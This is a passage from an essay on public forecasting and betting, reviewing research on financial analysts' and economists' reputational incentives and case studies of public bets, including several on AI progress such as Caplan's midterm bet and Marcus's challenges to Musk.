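The evidence on prominent positions differs from the evidence on experience. *Measuring the Career Concerns of Security Analysts* (Kubik and Hong, 2000) found that high-status brokerages were more likely than others to fire analysts with poor past forecasts. Analysts who kept their jobs after poor forecasts were more likely to stop covering the largest companies and the stocks that many other analysts follow. This demotion was also more common at high-status firms.

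As with the broadcaster in the previous section, someone whose position requires an excellent reputation can lose that position if their reputation slips even slightly. An analyst at a modest firm has less to lose.

It isn't obvious how to reconcile this with Clement and Tse's finding that analysts at large brokerages are bolder, since large brokerages often have high status too. These firms may punish inaccuracy but not boldness itself. They may also hire analysts who are good enough to depart from the consensus and be right. The distinction between inaccuracy and boldness would matter a lot for a public bet, because a bettor who is confident for good reason should expect to win, and a firm that cares about accuracy would have no reason to object.

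Brokerages also reward optimism. In *Analyzing the Analysts*, Hong and Kubik found that relatively accurate analysts were more likely to move up to a high-status firm, but so were optimistic ones, even when they were no more accurate than their peers. Optimism mattered more, and accuracy less, when analysts covered a stock that their own firm was helping to sell to investors, and during a stock-market mania.

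The reason in that case was probably commercial, since a brokerage makes money when people buy the stocks. People who work for AI companies or invest in them may be in a similar position. If the people who matter to someone's career prefer optimistic forecasts, a failed optimistic forecast could hurt them less than a failed pessimistic one, and L would depend on which side of the bet they took. The reverse would be true for a writer whose readers like to hear that AI is overrated.

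Whether forecasters are ahead of or behind their rivals also seems to affect how bold they are. Financial analysts compete each year for a place on an "All-star" list and for rewards within their firms. In *Tournaments of Financial Analysts*, Yin and Zhang used data from 1991 to 2007 and found that analysts who were behind partway through a contest were more likely than those who were ahead to become bolder in the time that remained. The difference was larger near the end of the contest and among inexperienced analysts.

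That is quite close to the argument from reputation about bets. Someone who is behind gains little by agreeing with everyone else and may catch up if a long shot succeeds, while someone who is ahead has a lead to protect. It also shows that inexperienced people aren't cautious by nature. The same junior analyst might stay close to the consensus early in the year, when a bold mistake could end a promising career, and abandon it late in the year, when nothing else will get them onto the list. If public debate works like this, the people who offer bets will often be those who think they are losing the competition for attention.

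### Business economists: established forecasters are bolder, if they want publicity

Macroeconomic forecasters are a better comparison for public figures than stock analysts are, because many of them speak to journalists as part of their job. Lamont (2002), in *Macroeconomic Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters*, found that these forecasters made more radical forecasts as they grew older and more established, and that their accuracy got worse as a result.

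Lamont used the forecasts that Business Week printed at the end of each year. *The Numbers Game* (University of Chicago Magazine, 1996), an account of his early results, describes a sample of 118 economists and 15 computer models between 1971 and 1992. For each extra ten years of experience, an economist's growth forecast was another 0.22 percentage points from the consensus. At that rate, the forecast of someone with 30 years' experience would be about 0.66 points further from the consensus than a newcomer's, and growth is often only 2 or 3%.

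Most of this change came from 11 people who founded consulting firms under their own names during the period. Their forecasts became much more unusual, while forecasters who stayed with one employer changed little over their careers. Lamont, who had worked for a forecasting firm, thought that people who own a firm want publicity more, and that a radical forecast makes them seem dynamic. The group is small, and people who leave a job to start a firm may be getting bolder anyway. Still, if secure standing let people take risks, those who stayed in one job for decades should have become bolder too.

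Lamont also concluded that bad predictions hurt a forecaster less than good ones help. This is the opposite of reputational asymmetry, at least for these forecasters.

Laster, Bennett and Geoum, in *Rational Bias in Macroeconomic Forecasts*, worked out how a desire for publicity could produce this behaviour, even among forecasters who all believe the same thing. They assume that an employer pays for accuracy and also for the attention that comes from being right. A forecaster who publishes the number x can then expect to earn

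w − s(µ − x)² + bP × f(x) / n(x).

Here w is the pay a forecaster would expect without a bonus if they published µ, the probability-weighted average of the possible outcomes. The middle term is the penalty for publishing anything other than µ, and s is larger if the employer cares more about accuracy. The last term is the expected bonus, where P is the value of the publicity for a correct forecast, b is the weight the employer gives that publicity, f(x) is the chance that x is correct, and n(x) is the number of forecasters who publish x and would share the credit.

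Suppose growth has a 50% chance of being 2%, a 25% chance of being 1% and a 25% chance of being 3%. A hundred forecasters know this, and those who turn out to be right share publicity worth $100,000. If all of them forecast 2%, each has a 50% chance of a $1,000 share, for an expected gain of $500. The first to switch to 3% has only a 25% chance of being right but would get the full $100,000, for an expected gain of $25,000. Others will switch too, until 50 people forecast 2%, 25 forecast 1% and 25 forecast 3%. Each can then expect $1,000, and nobody gains by switching.

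Half of the forecasters now publish a number they think is less likely than 2%. If employers also care about accuracy, and missing the average by a point lowers expected pay by $600, about 64 people forecast 2% and about 18 choose each of the other two numbers. The forecasters all agree about the economy, although their different forecasts might look like disagreement to an outsider.

Laster and colleagues tested the theory on 1,197 growth forecasts that 129 firms gave to the newsletter Blue Chip Economic Indicators between 1976 and 1995. Industrial corporations mainly use forecasts for their own planning, so they should care most about accuracy. Independent forecasters need publicity to attract clients. As the theory predicts, the independents' forecasts were on average 0.82 percentage points from the consensus, compared with only 0.37 points for industrial corporations. Banks' forecasts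 were also close to the consensus.

The type of firm accounted for only about 10% of the variation between forecasters. Laster and colleagues mention other economists' alternative explanation, that forecasters stray from the consensus because they are overconfident. Overconfidence alone wouldn't explain why independents stray twice as far as people at industrial firms, unless overconfident people are more likely to go independent, which seems plausible.

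The forecasters' boldness made them less accurate. Of the 38 firms with long records, only one beat the consensus over the whole period. Four beat it in the first half and ten in the second, but none did so in both. This is roughly what luck would produce. If success were pure luck, we would expect about one firm to beat the consensus in both halves, and there would be a 28% chance that none would.

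The best volunteers in Tetlock's tournament did much better than that. Each year, his project put the top 2% of forecasters into elite teams. Tetlock and colleagues report that some experts expected these people to fall back towards the average, as lucky winners would, but they didn't. Teamwork may have helped them, but the organisers could also use more than 200 questions to identify skill, whereas an annual survey provides one growth forecast a year. A single bet provides even less evidence of skill, so an audience that treats the winner as the better forecaster is mostly rewarding luck.

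Journalists also reward lucky forecasters. Business Week printed a profile, with a photograph, of the economist who had come closest the year before, and Blue Chip held an annual dinner for its winner. When Lawrence Meyer was nominated to the Federal Reserve Board in 1996, newspapers mentioned that his firm had twice produced Blue Chip's top forecast. But according to Laster and colleagues, reporters had good reason not to draw attention to the worst forecasters, because firms took part without payment and bad publicity would have driven them away.

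### Two results that point the other way

*Macroeconomic Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters in the Survey of Professional Forecasters* (1997) repeated Lamont's test with a survey run by the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia and got results that contradicted his. The paper argues that a difference in method between the two surveys could explain both results. An obvious candidate is that Business Week prints the forecasters' names, while the Philadelphia survey keeps them anonymous. If that is the difference that matters, experience makes forecasters bold only when they can get credit for being bold.

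Investment newsletters fit this pattern less easily, because their writers also have names to promote. Graham (1999), in *Herding among Investment Newsletters*, examined whether newsletters followed the recommendations of Value Line, a well-known investment adviser. Newsletters were more likely to do so if they had a high reputation, as the argument from reputation would predict. They were also more likely to do so if they had low ability, or if different analysts' private information tended to agree.

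Graham's result may be the most relevant to public figures, because he looked at reputation itself, whereas most of the other studies used years of experience. A forecaster with a high reputation and low ability has an audience that overrates them, much like the forecaster with private doubts in the previous section.

It's not clear why reputation would make newsletter writers cautious when founding a firm made economists bold. Perhaps a new consultancy has to attract clients, while a respected newsletter mainly has to keep its subscribers. If so, a famous researcher launching a company might take more public risks than an equally famous columnist whose readers renew every year. None of these studies tested this directly.

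### Why someone might make bold forecasts and still refuse to bet

Boldness in these studies is not quite the same as willingness to bet, because a forecaster can herd and still bet by taking the consensus side. Marcus did something like this in his bet with Brundage, if we take the early Metaculus forecast as the consensus. But by betting he gave up the main advantage of herding, which is that a forecaster who is wrong along with many others doesn't stand out. If AI does eight of the ten tasks by the deadline, the Metaculus forecasters who doubted it will mostly escape notice, while Marcus will have publicly lost a bet. So people who herd to avoid standing out have a reason to avoid bets on either side.

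The rewards described by Lamont and by Laster and colleagues depend on people noticing successes more than failures. A bet has published terms and a named winner, so a loss is as easy to notice as a win. Bets may therefore appeal less to publicity-seeking forecasters than the attention they attract would suggest.

Suppose that a public figure makes a startling forecast with a 20% chance of coming true. If it does, they gain $50,000 worth of reputation. If it doesn't, few people remember, and they lose only $5,000 worth. (These figures are again invented.) On average they gain

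0.2 × 50,000 − 0.8 × 5,000 = $6,000,

so the forecast is worth making even though it will probably be wrong.

Now suppose the public figure bets on the forecast at fair odds and everyone hears the result. A sensible audience that knew the forecast was a long shot would reduce their reputation by $12,500 for a loss, a quarter of what it would add for a win, so that the two balance on average. The expected gain would then fall from $6,000 to zero. If the audience ignored the odds and punished a loss as heavily as it rewarded a win, the public figure would lose $30,000 on average.

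In this example the public figure has nothing to fear from a sensible audience. They refuse the bet because they already get credit for their successes and very little blame for their failures, which is better for them than betting. This could explain why the same people make bold forecasts and decline to bet on them, even if they aren't unusually sensitive to embarrassment and don't have much reputation to lose.

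The two explanations also differ on who should be most reluctant to bet. If people refuse to protect a high reputation, the most eminent forecasters should be the most reluctant, even when their forecasts are cautious. If people refuse because unscored forecasts benefit them so much, those who make the most startling forecasts should be the most reluctant, whether or not they are eminent.

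## What happened to well-known people who lost public bets?

Both explanations assume that losing a public bet would do a well-known forecaster real harm. A few well-known people have lost such bets, so we can check whether they kept their jobs and audiences, and whether critics still bring up the losses.

### Paul Ehrlich and the price of metals

Ehrlich was one of the best-known scientists in America when he made his bet with Simon in 1980. He expected population growth to make raw materials scarcer, while Simon expected human ingenuity to make them cheaper. Ehrlich and two colleagues picked five metals (chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten) and made an imaginary purchase of $200 worth of each. Simon would pay them the difference if the bundle cost more after ten years, adjusted for inflation, and they would pay him if it cost less. The bundle's inflation-adjusted price fell by more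 than half, and in October 1990 Ehrlich posted Simon a cheque for $576.07.

Ehrlich paid but didn't concede the argument. He thought metal prices were a poor guide to the state of the environment. He was also somewhat unlucky, since metal prices swing widely and he would have won the same bet in many other decades.

Paul Ehrlich remained a professor at Stanford after losing his bet on metal prices. He won two major environmental awards, the Tyler Prize in 1998 and the Blue Planet Prize in 1999, and the Royal Society elected him a foreign member in 2012. The people who gave him these honours were judging his work in ecology and may not have cared about the bet.

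Paul Ehrlich's critics still bring up the bet he lost to Julian Simon. But they also bring up his 1968 book *The Population Bomb*, in which he forecast that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s, a forecast he had not bet on. It's hard to say that the bet hurt his reputation more than the book did.

Ehrlich later offered Simon further bets, and Simon turned them down. A reader of Caplan's blog, Bet On It, pointed out that their positions had reversed. Ehrlich had already lost once, so another loss would hurt his reputation less than a loss would hurt Simon's, and a win would help it more. Simon also objected to what the new bets would measure, so we can't be sure he refused in order to protect his record.

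### Tyler Cowen and the unemployment rate

Cowen had worried that a duty to bet would be a tax on ideas, but he still bet Caplan that US unemployment would not fall below 5% before September 2033. If it did, Cowen would immediately owe $10, and if it didn't, Caplan would owe him $1 (Caplan, Econlib, 2016). For the bet to be worth taking, Cowen had to be at least 91% sure of winning, the same as Brundage. The rate fell to 4.9% in January 2016, so Cowen lost with almost 18 years to go.

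The result was informative even though the sum was trivial. Suppose a reader was undecided between Cowen's view, which gave unemployment at most a 9% chance of falling that low, and a rival view that gave it an 80% chance (an invented figure). After the result, the reader should give Cowen's view only about a 10% chance of being right.

In Marginal Revolution's *The employment to population ratio, revisited* (2016), Cowen admitted that he had been wrong to stress unemployment over other measures of the labour market. He said he would gladly pay the ten dollars, and doubted that he had ever made someone else so happy by spending that amount. But he pointed out that the share of the population in work had recovered much less than the unemployment rate, which suggested to him a lasting change.

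He also thought the episode showed what is wrong with betting on ideas. In his view, a bet locks people into positions and gets them rooting for an outcome. When it ends, everyone discusses the two bettors' relative status, and the winner celebrates instead of thinking about what he might have missed. Cowen felt, "in a funny way", that he had won, because he was the only one admitting mistakes.

Caplan replied to each point on Econlib. He welcomed being locked in, if that meant having to state a position clearly, and saw no harm in rooting for an outcome that neither bettor could affect. He agreed that the result was partly about status but thought it should be. A lost bet doesn't prove a theory wrong, but he called it an "ironclad reason" to have less confidence in the theory and in the judgement of the person who held it.

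Some of Caplan's readers were unimpressed with Cowen. One said his complaints sounded like sour grapes and would have been more convincing before he lost. This is a little unfair, because Cowen had published his "tax upon ideas" objection in 2009, although his complaint about celebrating winners was new. The winner of a bet can lose some goodwill too. Two readers thought Caplan's victory post was tone-deaf or gloating, though one of them reread it and apologised.

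In Noahpinion's *Yes, the cyclicalists really won the bet* (2016), the economics blogger Noah Smith reported that Paul Krugman had also claimed the result as support for his own account of the recession. Smith mostly agreed with Caplan and Krugman. He argued that Cowen's measure was misleading because many baby boomers were retiring, and that about 75% of the fall in employment among working-age people had already been reversed.

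None of this seems to have lasted. Cowen interviewed his old opponent on his own series, Conversations with Tyler, in *Bryan Caplan on Learning Across Disciplines (Ep. 40)* (2018). Ten years after the loss, Fortune's *Top economist Tyler Cowen on the biggest problem of the AI age* (2026) presented his views on AI and jobs, and it says the problem is "not mass unemployment". It isn't obvious from this that losing a bet about unemployment made journalists less willing to consult him on the subject.

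### Bryan Caplan's winning record

Caplan had an unusual reputation to protect because he was known for never losing a bet. When his record reached 20–0 in January 2020, another writer on Econlib compared it to calling 20 coin tosses correctly, at odds of more than a million to one against.

Caplan put this record at risk with a bet about AI. ChatGPT had just earned a D on one of his economics midterms, and he estimated in *AI Bet!* that at least 95% of new technologies deliver less than promised. Matthew Barnett, then a researcher at Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, was more optimistic, and they each bet $500 on whether an AI could get A's on at least five of Caplan's six most recent midterms by 30 January 2029. Barnett would choose the AI, and Caplan would grade its answers as he would a student's. If Barnett thought an exam or its grading was unfair, he could appeal to another economist.

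Three months later, GPT-4 took the exam that ChatGPT had nearly failed. In *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A*, Caplan gave it 73 out of 100, when an A required 60, and said it would have had the fourth-highest score in the class. "Base rates have clearly failed me," he wrote. He first thought his blog post had got into the model's training data, so he tried an exam he had never discussed online. GPT-4 scored 74 out of 90 on that one, as he reported in *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A*.

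Bryan Caplan still didn't concede, because he gave himself a 10–15% chance of winning by luck. In *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A*, Barnett wasn't yet certain of winning either, because GPT-4 hadn't earned its A by a huge margin. The median forecast on Metaculus' *When will Bryan Caplan first announce that he lost a bet?* (2020) was that he would do so in January 2025, about four years before this bet's deadline. Models have improved so much since GPT-4 that Caplan will almost certainly lose.

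The likely loss did bring him publicity. The Guardian interviewed him about it in *This economist won every bet he made on the future* (2023), where he said he had won all 23 of his completed bets but expected to lose this one. This fits the idea that a loss by someone who always wins is bigger news than another win. But the interview was friendly, and he used much of it to explain why even impressive technologies usually take a long time to change the economy.

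One loss should hardly change a sensible audience's opinion of Caplan. With the win rates from the earlier example (70% for a good forecaster and 50% for an ordinary one), an audience that starts out 10% sure that he is good should be 99.6% sure after 23 straight wins and still about 99.4% sure after a loss. The real drop could be larger, because Caplan mostly bets against dramatic change, and an ordinary forecaster might win many such bets. Readers might also trust him less on AI in particular, where his usual approach had failed.

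Some people were never impressed by the record. Caplan wrote on Econlib in 2020 that Cowen's standard reply was that someone who really knew more than others should be making a fortune in the financial markets. This suggests that a famous bettor may gain little from winning, even over many bets.

People kept betting with Caplan and following his bets. In March 2024, Metaculus launched a collection of forecasting questions about them. *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky* describes Caplan's wager with Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky wins $5,000 if, in at least one year by the end of 2044, the world economy is at least four times its 2024 size or at most half of it. Otherwise Caplan wins $1,000. Caplan decides whether Karnofsky has won, a term Karnofsky would hardly have accepted if he doubted Caplan's honesty. Publicly admitting a mistake,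 as Caplan did about GPT-4, can help earn that trust.

### Admitting the loss but not the mistake

In 2009, the economist John Quiggin agreed to a version of Caplan's bet on European unemployment. A commenter on Quiggin (2009) predicted that the loser might admit losing but would never admit being wrong. Caplan won the bet, which required Europe's unemployment rate to be at least 1.5 percentage points above America's. According to Bet On It's *I Win My European Unemployment Bet*, the gap exceeded that threshold by two full points.

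The reader's prediction fits Mark Steyn, a conservative commentator, well. In 2008, Steyn bet Caplan that a large country would leave the European Union by the start of 2020. After Britain voted to leave in June 2016, Caplan (2016) said that he expected to lose but wouldn't pay until Britain was officially out. Britain left on 31 January 2020, so Steyn lost by a month. In a reply that Caplan quoted, Steyn said he had expected popular hostility to the EU to find political expression, as it had. He treated the long delay as more evidence that elites were resisting the voters.

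Steyn had a point, but so did one of Caplan's readers, who argued that the two men had really disagreed about whether the EU was close to collapse. A single departure was little evidence for Steyn's side of that disagreement, and another reader thought it was a very bad proxy for collapse.

The economist David Henderson admitted his loss much more directly. He had bet Caplan $100 that the share of young Americans enrolled at four-year colleges would fall by more than a tenth between 2009 and 2019, but it rose from 29.6% to 30.4%. "I lost and I lost spectacularly," he wrote on Econlib, though he added that he might have had a chance if they had used figures for 2021.

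Tetlock's experts defended their failed forecasts in much the same way. Someone who loses a bet has to pay, but can still argue about what the result means.

Excuses can annoy people more than the loss does. One reader was puzzled by Cowen's defensiveness and thought he should have shrugged. Caplan has faced similar criticism over a bet on global temperatures that some of his readers are sure he will lose. One of them was disappointed that Caplan had suggested he was right in spirit, not that his prediction was wrong. If these readers are typical, a well-known bettor can avoid some of the damage to their reputation by admitting the mistake.

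### Losing to someone more famous

Ted Seides may have benefited overall from a bet he lost to the famous investor Warren Buffett. Seides was an executive at Protégé Partners, a firm that invested in hedge funds, when he took up Buffett's challenge. Buffett bet that a cheap fund tracking the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, would beat a selection of hedge funds over the ten years from January 2008. Protégé picked five funds that each invested in many hedge funds. The index fund gained about 126%, and Protégé's five gained about 36% on average. The stakes went to a charity Buffett had chosen.

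Seides conceded in 2017, before the ten years were up, and published an article on why he had lost. That year he also started Capital Allocators, a podcast of interviews with professional investors, which found a large audience in the industry. He was little known to the general public before the bet, and articles about him still mention it.

This looks like a case where the attention was worth more than the lost standing, which would make L in the break-even formula negative. But Seides already had good contacts in finance, and the podcast might have done just as well without Buffett. We also can't infer much from his experience about what Buffett would have suffered by losing. Buffett had far more standing at risk and still accepted a public ten-year bet, which counts against the idea that eminent people have too much to lose by betting.

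### Geoffrey Hinton's forecast about radiologists

Hinton, whose research on neural networks helped make modern AI possible, made one of the field's best-known failed forecasts. At a conference in Toronto in 2016, he said people should stop training radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical scans. He thought AI would obviously outperform them within five years, although he allowed that it might take ten. Ten years later, hospitals still train and hire radiologists in large numbers.

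Hinton did not bet on his forecast, but people remember it. It appears regularly in articles about AI and jobs, and critics such as Marcus have used it against him. In 2025 Hinton told the New York Times that he had spoken too broadly, that he had meant only image analysis, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

Meanwhile, Hinton's standing rose. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, and the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics. His warnings about the dangers of AI received worldwide coverage after he left Google in 2023. As with Ehrlich, the prizes were for scientific work, so they don't show that people trust his forecasts.

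If Hinton had bet on his forecast and lost, critics would have had a named winner and a date on which to celebrate. A bet would also have forced him to decide in 2016 whether he was forecasting how well AI could read scans or how many radiologists hospitals would need. Without one, he could narrow the claim later. But his original advice was so specific and easy to quote that critics hardly needed a bet. A lost bet might do much more to harm the reputation of a public figure whose forecasts are vague enough for people to forget.

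### How much can a handful of losers tell us?

None of these people seems to have lost a post or a large part of their audience because of a bet. That counts against the idea that one public loss usually ruins an established reputation, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. Even if one lost bet in five ruined a career, there would be about a 33% chance (0.8⁵) that five losers in a row would all come through unharmed.

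Anyone who expected a loss to be disastrous would probably have refused to bet, so we would never see what losing did to them. We are also more likely to hear about losers who stayed prominent than about any who faded away. Matthew Simmons, a Houston banker, bet $10,000 that oil would average at least $200 a barrel in 2010, in 2005 dollars. It averaged $71, but he died before the bet was settled, so we can't tell how losing would have affected his reputation.

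Many of the people who lost these bets were also professors, and universities don't usually dismiss tenured professors for a bad forecast. The junior stock analysts whom Hong and colleagues studied had no such protection. The head of an AI company might be at greater risk than Cowen was, if investors or staff took a lost bet as a sign of bad judgement.

We also don't know how these people would have done without the bet. Cowen might have had even more influence, or Ehrlich fewer critics. A good test would compare equally prominent people who made the same failed forecast, only some of whom had bet on it. Ehrlich's famine forecast and Hinton's advice are the closest examples we have of forecasters who didn't bet, and both attracted lasting criticism.

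Losing a public bet therefore seems to do little visible harm to established academics, and the effect on everyone else is uncertain. A loser could still miss a few invitations, or lose some trust on one subject, without it showing in a list of posts and prizes. Well-known forecasters also have to guess at the harm before they bet. If they imagine years of mockery, they may refuse even if most of their audience would have forgotten the bet within a month.

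## Why were public challenges to bet on AI refused or left unanswered?

Established people who lost public bets mostly kept their posts and audiences. Even so, several prominent challenges to bet on AI have not led to a bet, including one for $10 million. The people who declined may have been protecting their reputations. They may also have disliked the odds, wanted to avoid the trouble of arranging a bet, or agreed with the challenger more than the challenger realised.

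### Gary Marcus's challenges to Elon Musk

At the end of May 2022, Musk told Twitter co-founder Jack Dorsey that AGI would most likely arrive by 2029. Marcus offered to bet $100,000 that it wouldn't. In *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider*, he listed five tasks he thought AI would still be unable to do in 2029. Four of them, about films, novels, bug-free code and mathematical proofs, are also in his later bet with Brundage. The fifth was cooking competently in an unfamiliar kitchen. Musk would win if AI could do at least three. Marcus later added that a single system would have to do all three, because three separate systems wouldn't be general.

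Wadhwa matched the $100,000, and other people raised the total to $500,000. Kevin Kelly, a co-founder of the Long Now Foundation, offered to host the bet on the foundation's website. Marcus told VentureBeat it would be "terrific fun" if Musk responded, but Musk didn't.

The terms were reasonable enough for other people to take them seriously. Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, was happy with Marcus's definition of AGI. Marcus and Brundage drew on Marcus's challenges to Musk for their own bet, so someone did eventually accept similar criteria. Musk might have won, because AI has improved so much at reading, coding and formal proofs since 2022 that three of the five tests no longer look out of reach by 2029.

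In April 2024, Musk moved his forecast earlier, guessing in an interview that AI would be smarter than any one human "probably around the end of next year" (Morris, 2024, *Elon Musk predicts AI will be smarter than humans by next year*). Marcus offered to bet him $1 million that this wouldn't happen by the end of 2025. Damion Hankejh, an investor, raised the offer to $10 million, and Marcus put it to Musk in a second open letter, *$10 million says we won't see human-superior AGI*.

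Musk again did not respond. According to Marcus, the Wall Street Journal asked Musk's representatives about the bet and got no reply. A prediction market set up by one of Marcus's readers gave a 93% chance that Musk would decline.

Marcus then wrote that in Musk's place he wouldn't have taken the bet either. As he understood the claim, AI would have to match the best humans at every kind of intellectual work, so he and Hankejh could win by pointing to a single exception. His list of likely exceptions included learning a new video game within hours and making Nobel-calibre discoveries. It also included babysitting and riding a mountain bike through a forest, though few people would call either of these intellectual work.

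Because Musk never accepted, no judge ruled on his claim about 2025. As Marcus read the claim, Musk would almost certainly have lost, because at the end of that year experts could still do many things that no AI system could. Musk had already made a weaker claim that July, when he said at a demonstration that his company's new model, Grok 4, was smarter than "almost all graduate students in all disciplines simultaneously" (Fortune, 2025). He doesn't appear to have answered either challenge since.

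Unfavorable betting terms explain Musk's silence in 2024 better than his silence in 2022. If he meant that the end of 2025 was his central guess, he thought AI was about as likely to arrive after that date as before it. Even if he was sincere, he could then expect no gain on average from an even-money bet with that deadline. In 2022, however, he had called AGI by 2029 "most likely", so an even-money bet on that date should have appealed to him.

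The money was also too small to matter to Musk. Wadhwa and Marcus called half a million dollars "chump change" for him. If he had $200 billion, it meant about as much to him as 50 cents means to someone with $200,000, and $10 million meant about as much as ten dollars. But the possible loss was also too small to deter him, so he would mostly have been risking his reputation, time and attention.

Musk seems more likely to have left Marcus's challenge unanswered because his reputation had nothing to gain than because he feared the embarrassment of losing. Few of his admirers would have thought more of him for beating Marcus, and any answer would have given Marcus an enormous audience. Musk had also kept his following through earlier failed predictions. As Marcus pointed out in his first letter, Musk had been promising self-driving cars within about two years since 2015.

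Musk doesn't seem to object to betting itself. The writer Sam Harris, a former friend, says that early in the pandemic Musk bet him $1 million against a $1,000 bottle of tequila that the United States would not see 35,000 cases of COVID-19. The bet made financial sense for Musk only if he was at least 99.9% sure of winning. According to Fortune (2025), Harris texted him after the country passed that number and got no answer.

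This account comes from one side of a broken friendship, so it may leave something out. If it's accurate, Musk took terrible odds in private and ignored far better ones in public, as someone protecting a reputation might do. But the private bet was with a friend, while the public one would have been with a persistent critic, which could also explain the difference.

### Freddie deBoer's offer to Scott Alexander

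In February 2026 the writer Freddie deBoer challenged Alexander to a bet about the US economy. In *I'm Offering Scott Alexander a Wager About AI's Effects*, deBoer complained that most people in the media had accepted wild predictions about AI without evidence, and wrote that a bet was the only way left to get anyone to take scepticism seriously. He chose Alexander because Alexander had helped to write AI 2027, a scenario of very fast progress. Precariat Musings' *People are now making wagers on when the Singularity will kick off* quotes deBoer as hoping to "get a little juice" from the challenge, which a challenger can do without winning.

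DeBoer offered to bet $5,000 that the economy would remain basically normal until 14 February 2029. He defined "normal" by 17 conditions and would win only if all of them held. *Would Freddie deBoer win his proposed bet with Scott Alexander*, a page on the play-money prediction market Manifold, reproduces the list. For example, unemployment must be no higher than 18%, and average inflation must stay between −2% and 18% a year. The S&P 500 must be no more than 60% below or 225% above its level in February 2026. Employment in professional and business services must not have fallen by more than 35%.

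Traders on Manifold also bet on the conditions separately. Some of the ones they doubted were:

| Condition | Probability that it holds |
|---|---|
| Real GDP is between 30% below and 35% above its February 2026 level | 86% |
| Combined employment of software developers, accountants, lawyers, consultants and writers is down by no more than 45% | 85% |
| The top 1% receive less than 35% of income | 85% |
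| Productivity has grown by no more than 8% in any year, or 20% over three years | 78% |
| No single occupational category has lost half its jobs | 71% |

If these five conditions were independent, there would be only a 34% chance of all of them holding. But traders gave deBoer a 61% chance of meeting all 17. They probably expected any failures to come together, since an upheaval large enough to break one condition would tend to break several.

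According to Precariat Musings, Alexander replied that his median date for AGI was "more like early 2030s" and that such large economic effects might take a few more years. He was willing to make the same bet for 2036. Precariat Musings describes this as accepting the bet on a condition. TBPN Digest's *Writer Fredrik deBoer bets against AI economic apocalypse* (2026), a summary of an interview with deBoer, calls the bet unsettled and reports that deBoer thought Alexander was retreating from an extravagant claim to a safer one. Alexander's reply moved the deadline by seven years, which makes it a counter-offer, and deBoer doesn't seem to have accepted it, so there is probably no bet.

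Alexander had not predicted an economic upheaval by 2029. If he had, deBoer's complaint would be fair. *My AI Opinions* (Alexander, 2026) gave AGI, meaning AI that can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, a 25% chance by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. These figures suggest a chance of roughly 30% by early 2029, and less for effects on the scale deBoer described. Others had come close to predicting such an upheaval, including Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, who had just said that AI would fully automate most white-collar tasks within 12 to 18 months.

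Alexander therefore seems to have agreed with deBoer that the economy would more likely than not stay within the bounds. So he had no reason to accept the bet at even odds, regardless of how he thought losing would affect his reputation.

Changing the odds might have worked better than changing the date. If Alexander had put up $1,000 against deBoer's $5,000, Alexander would have needed a 17% chance of winning to break even on average, and deBoer would have needed 83%. Given how confident deBoer sounds in his scepticism, he should have been happy with those odds.

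Keeping the same bounds until 2036 would have changed the bet greatly. The economy would have to grow by about 10.5% a year to break the upper limit on GDP within three years, but just over 3% a year would be enough over ten years, and that could happen without AI. Alexander may have intended to adjust the numbers, but if he didn't, deBoer had good reason to refuse.

In *AI and the Economy*, the economist Arnold Kling gave deBoer about a 60% chance of winning over three years but expected many or all of his benchmarks to fail within six or eight. He also thought deBoer's scepticism extended well beyond 2029. If so, deBoer's reluctance to bet on 2036 needs explaining as much as Alexander's reluctance to bet on 2029.

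Both men would also have had trouble with the wording. Kling warned that deBoer could lose because some tiny occupation had shrunk from 200,000 jobs to 100,000. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics sorts jobs into 23 major groups, but also into hundreds of narrow occupations, such as interpreters and translators. Suppose that any category, large or small, has one chance in a thousand of losing half its jobs within three years, independently of the others. With 23 categories, the chance that at least one does so is about 2%. With 800, it is

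1 − 0.999⁸⁰⁰ = 55%.

The meaning of "category" could therefore decide who had the better side of the bet. The LessWrong user zeshen, who copied out the conditions on that forum, sided with deBoer on all but this one.

Other readers thought the bounds were absurdly wide. In a comment under Kling's post, deBoer answered that unemployment had reached 15% only five years earlier for reasons unrelated to AI, and that he had found it hard to set bounds that an ordinary disaster wouldn't break. But one Manifold trader pointed out that growth could be unprecedented and still fall just inside the bounds, so deBoer would win even though events had largely supported Alexander.

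Alexander's past behaviour also counts against the argument from reputation. In June 2022 he bet a commenter $100 that AI image generators would learn to follow complicated instructions within three years, as the Astral Codex Ten Podcast recounts. *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* (Alexander, 2025) reports that he claimed victory that September, but an independent evaluator disagreed. Newer systems failed in January 2024, and ChatGPT met the criteria in 2025. Alexander took the bet even though beating a commenter could do little for a famous blogger's standing and he risked looking foolish in front of a large readership.

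Counter-offers help us tell whether someone refused a bet because of its terms or because they feared losing in public. Someone who objects only to the terms can suggest better ones, while someone who fears a public loss has little reason to. Alexander made a counter-offer and Musk did not. This isn't conclusive, because offering a bet that nobody can lose for ten years is also a fairly easy way to look willing.

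### A betting column that ran short of bettors

In 2018, AI Magazine, published by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, started a column that invited researchers to bet on the future of their field. In 2021, the editors Welty, Paritosh and Bollacker wrote in *Betting on bets* that researchers had universally approved of the idea but had responded with "nearly universal silence" to requests for actual bets.

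The column had published three full bets, on voice interfaces, autonomous weapons and whether machine learning would stop needing people to label its data. All three required "direct, in-person arm twisting". One editor took a side in the first bet himself. A colleague recruited the bettors for the second at a symposium. For the third, the editors took over a conference workshop for an hour, divided the participants into groups and had them argue for each side. One group was interested enough to keep working on its bet for nearly a year.

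The editors suggested that researchers might be put off by a 50% chance of public "shaming", since one side of every bet turns out to be wrong. This differs from reputational asymmetry because both bettors face the same risk, whether or not they are famous. Each also has a 50% chance of being publicly right, so the risk of shame explains the silence only if the shame of losing outweighs the credit for winning.

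The editors also suggested that a researcher's career depends on papers, citations and leaderboard places, and that a published bet brings less prestige than a journal article, even though the column was peer-reviewed. In the break-even formula, G was therefore small for everyone. S was zero because the column asked only for a claim, a position and a short rationale, not money.

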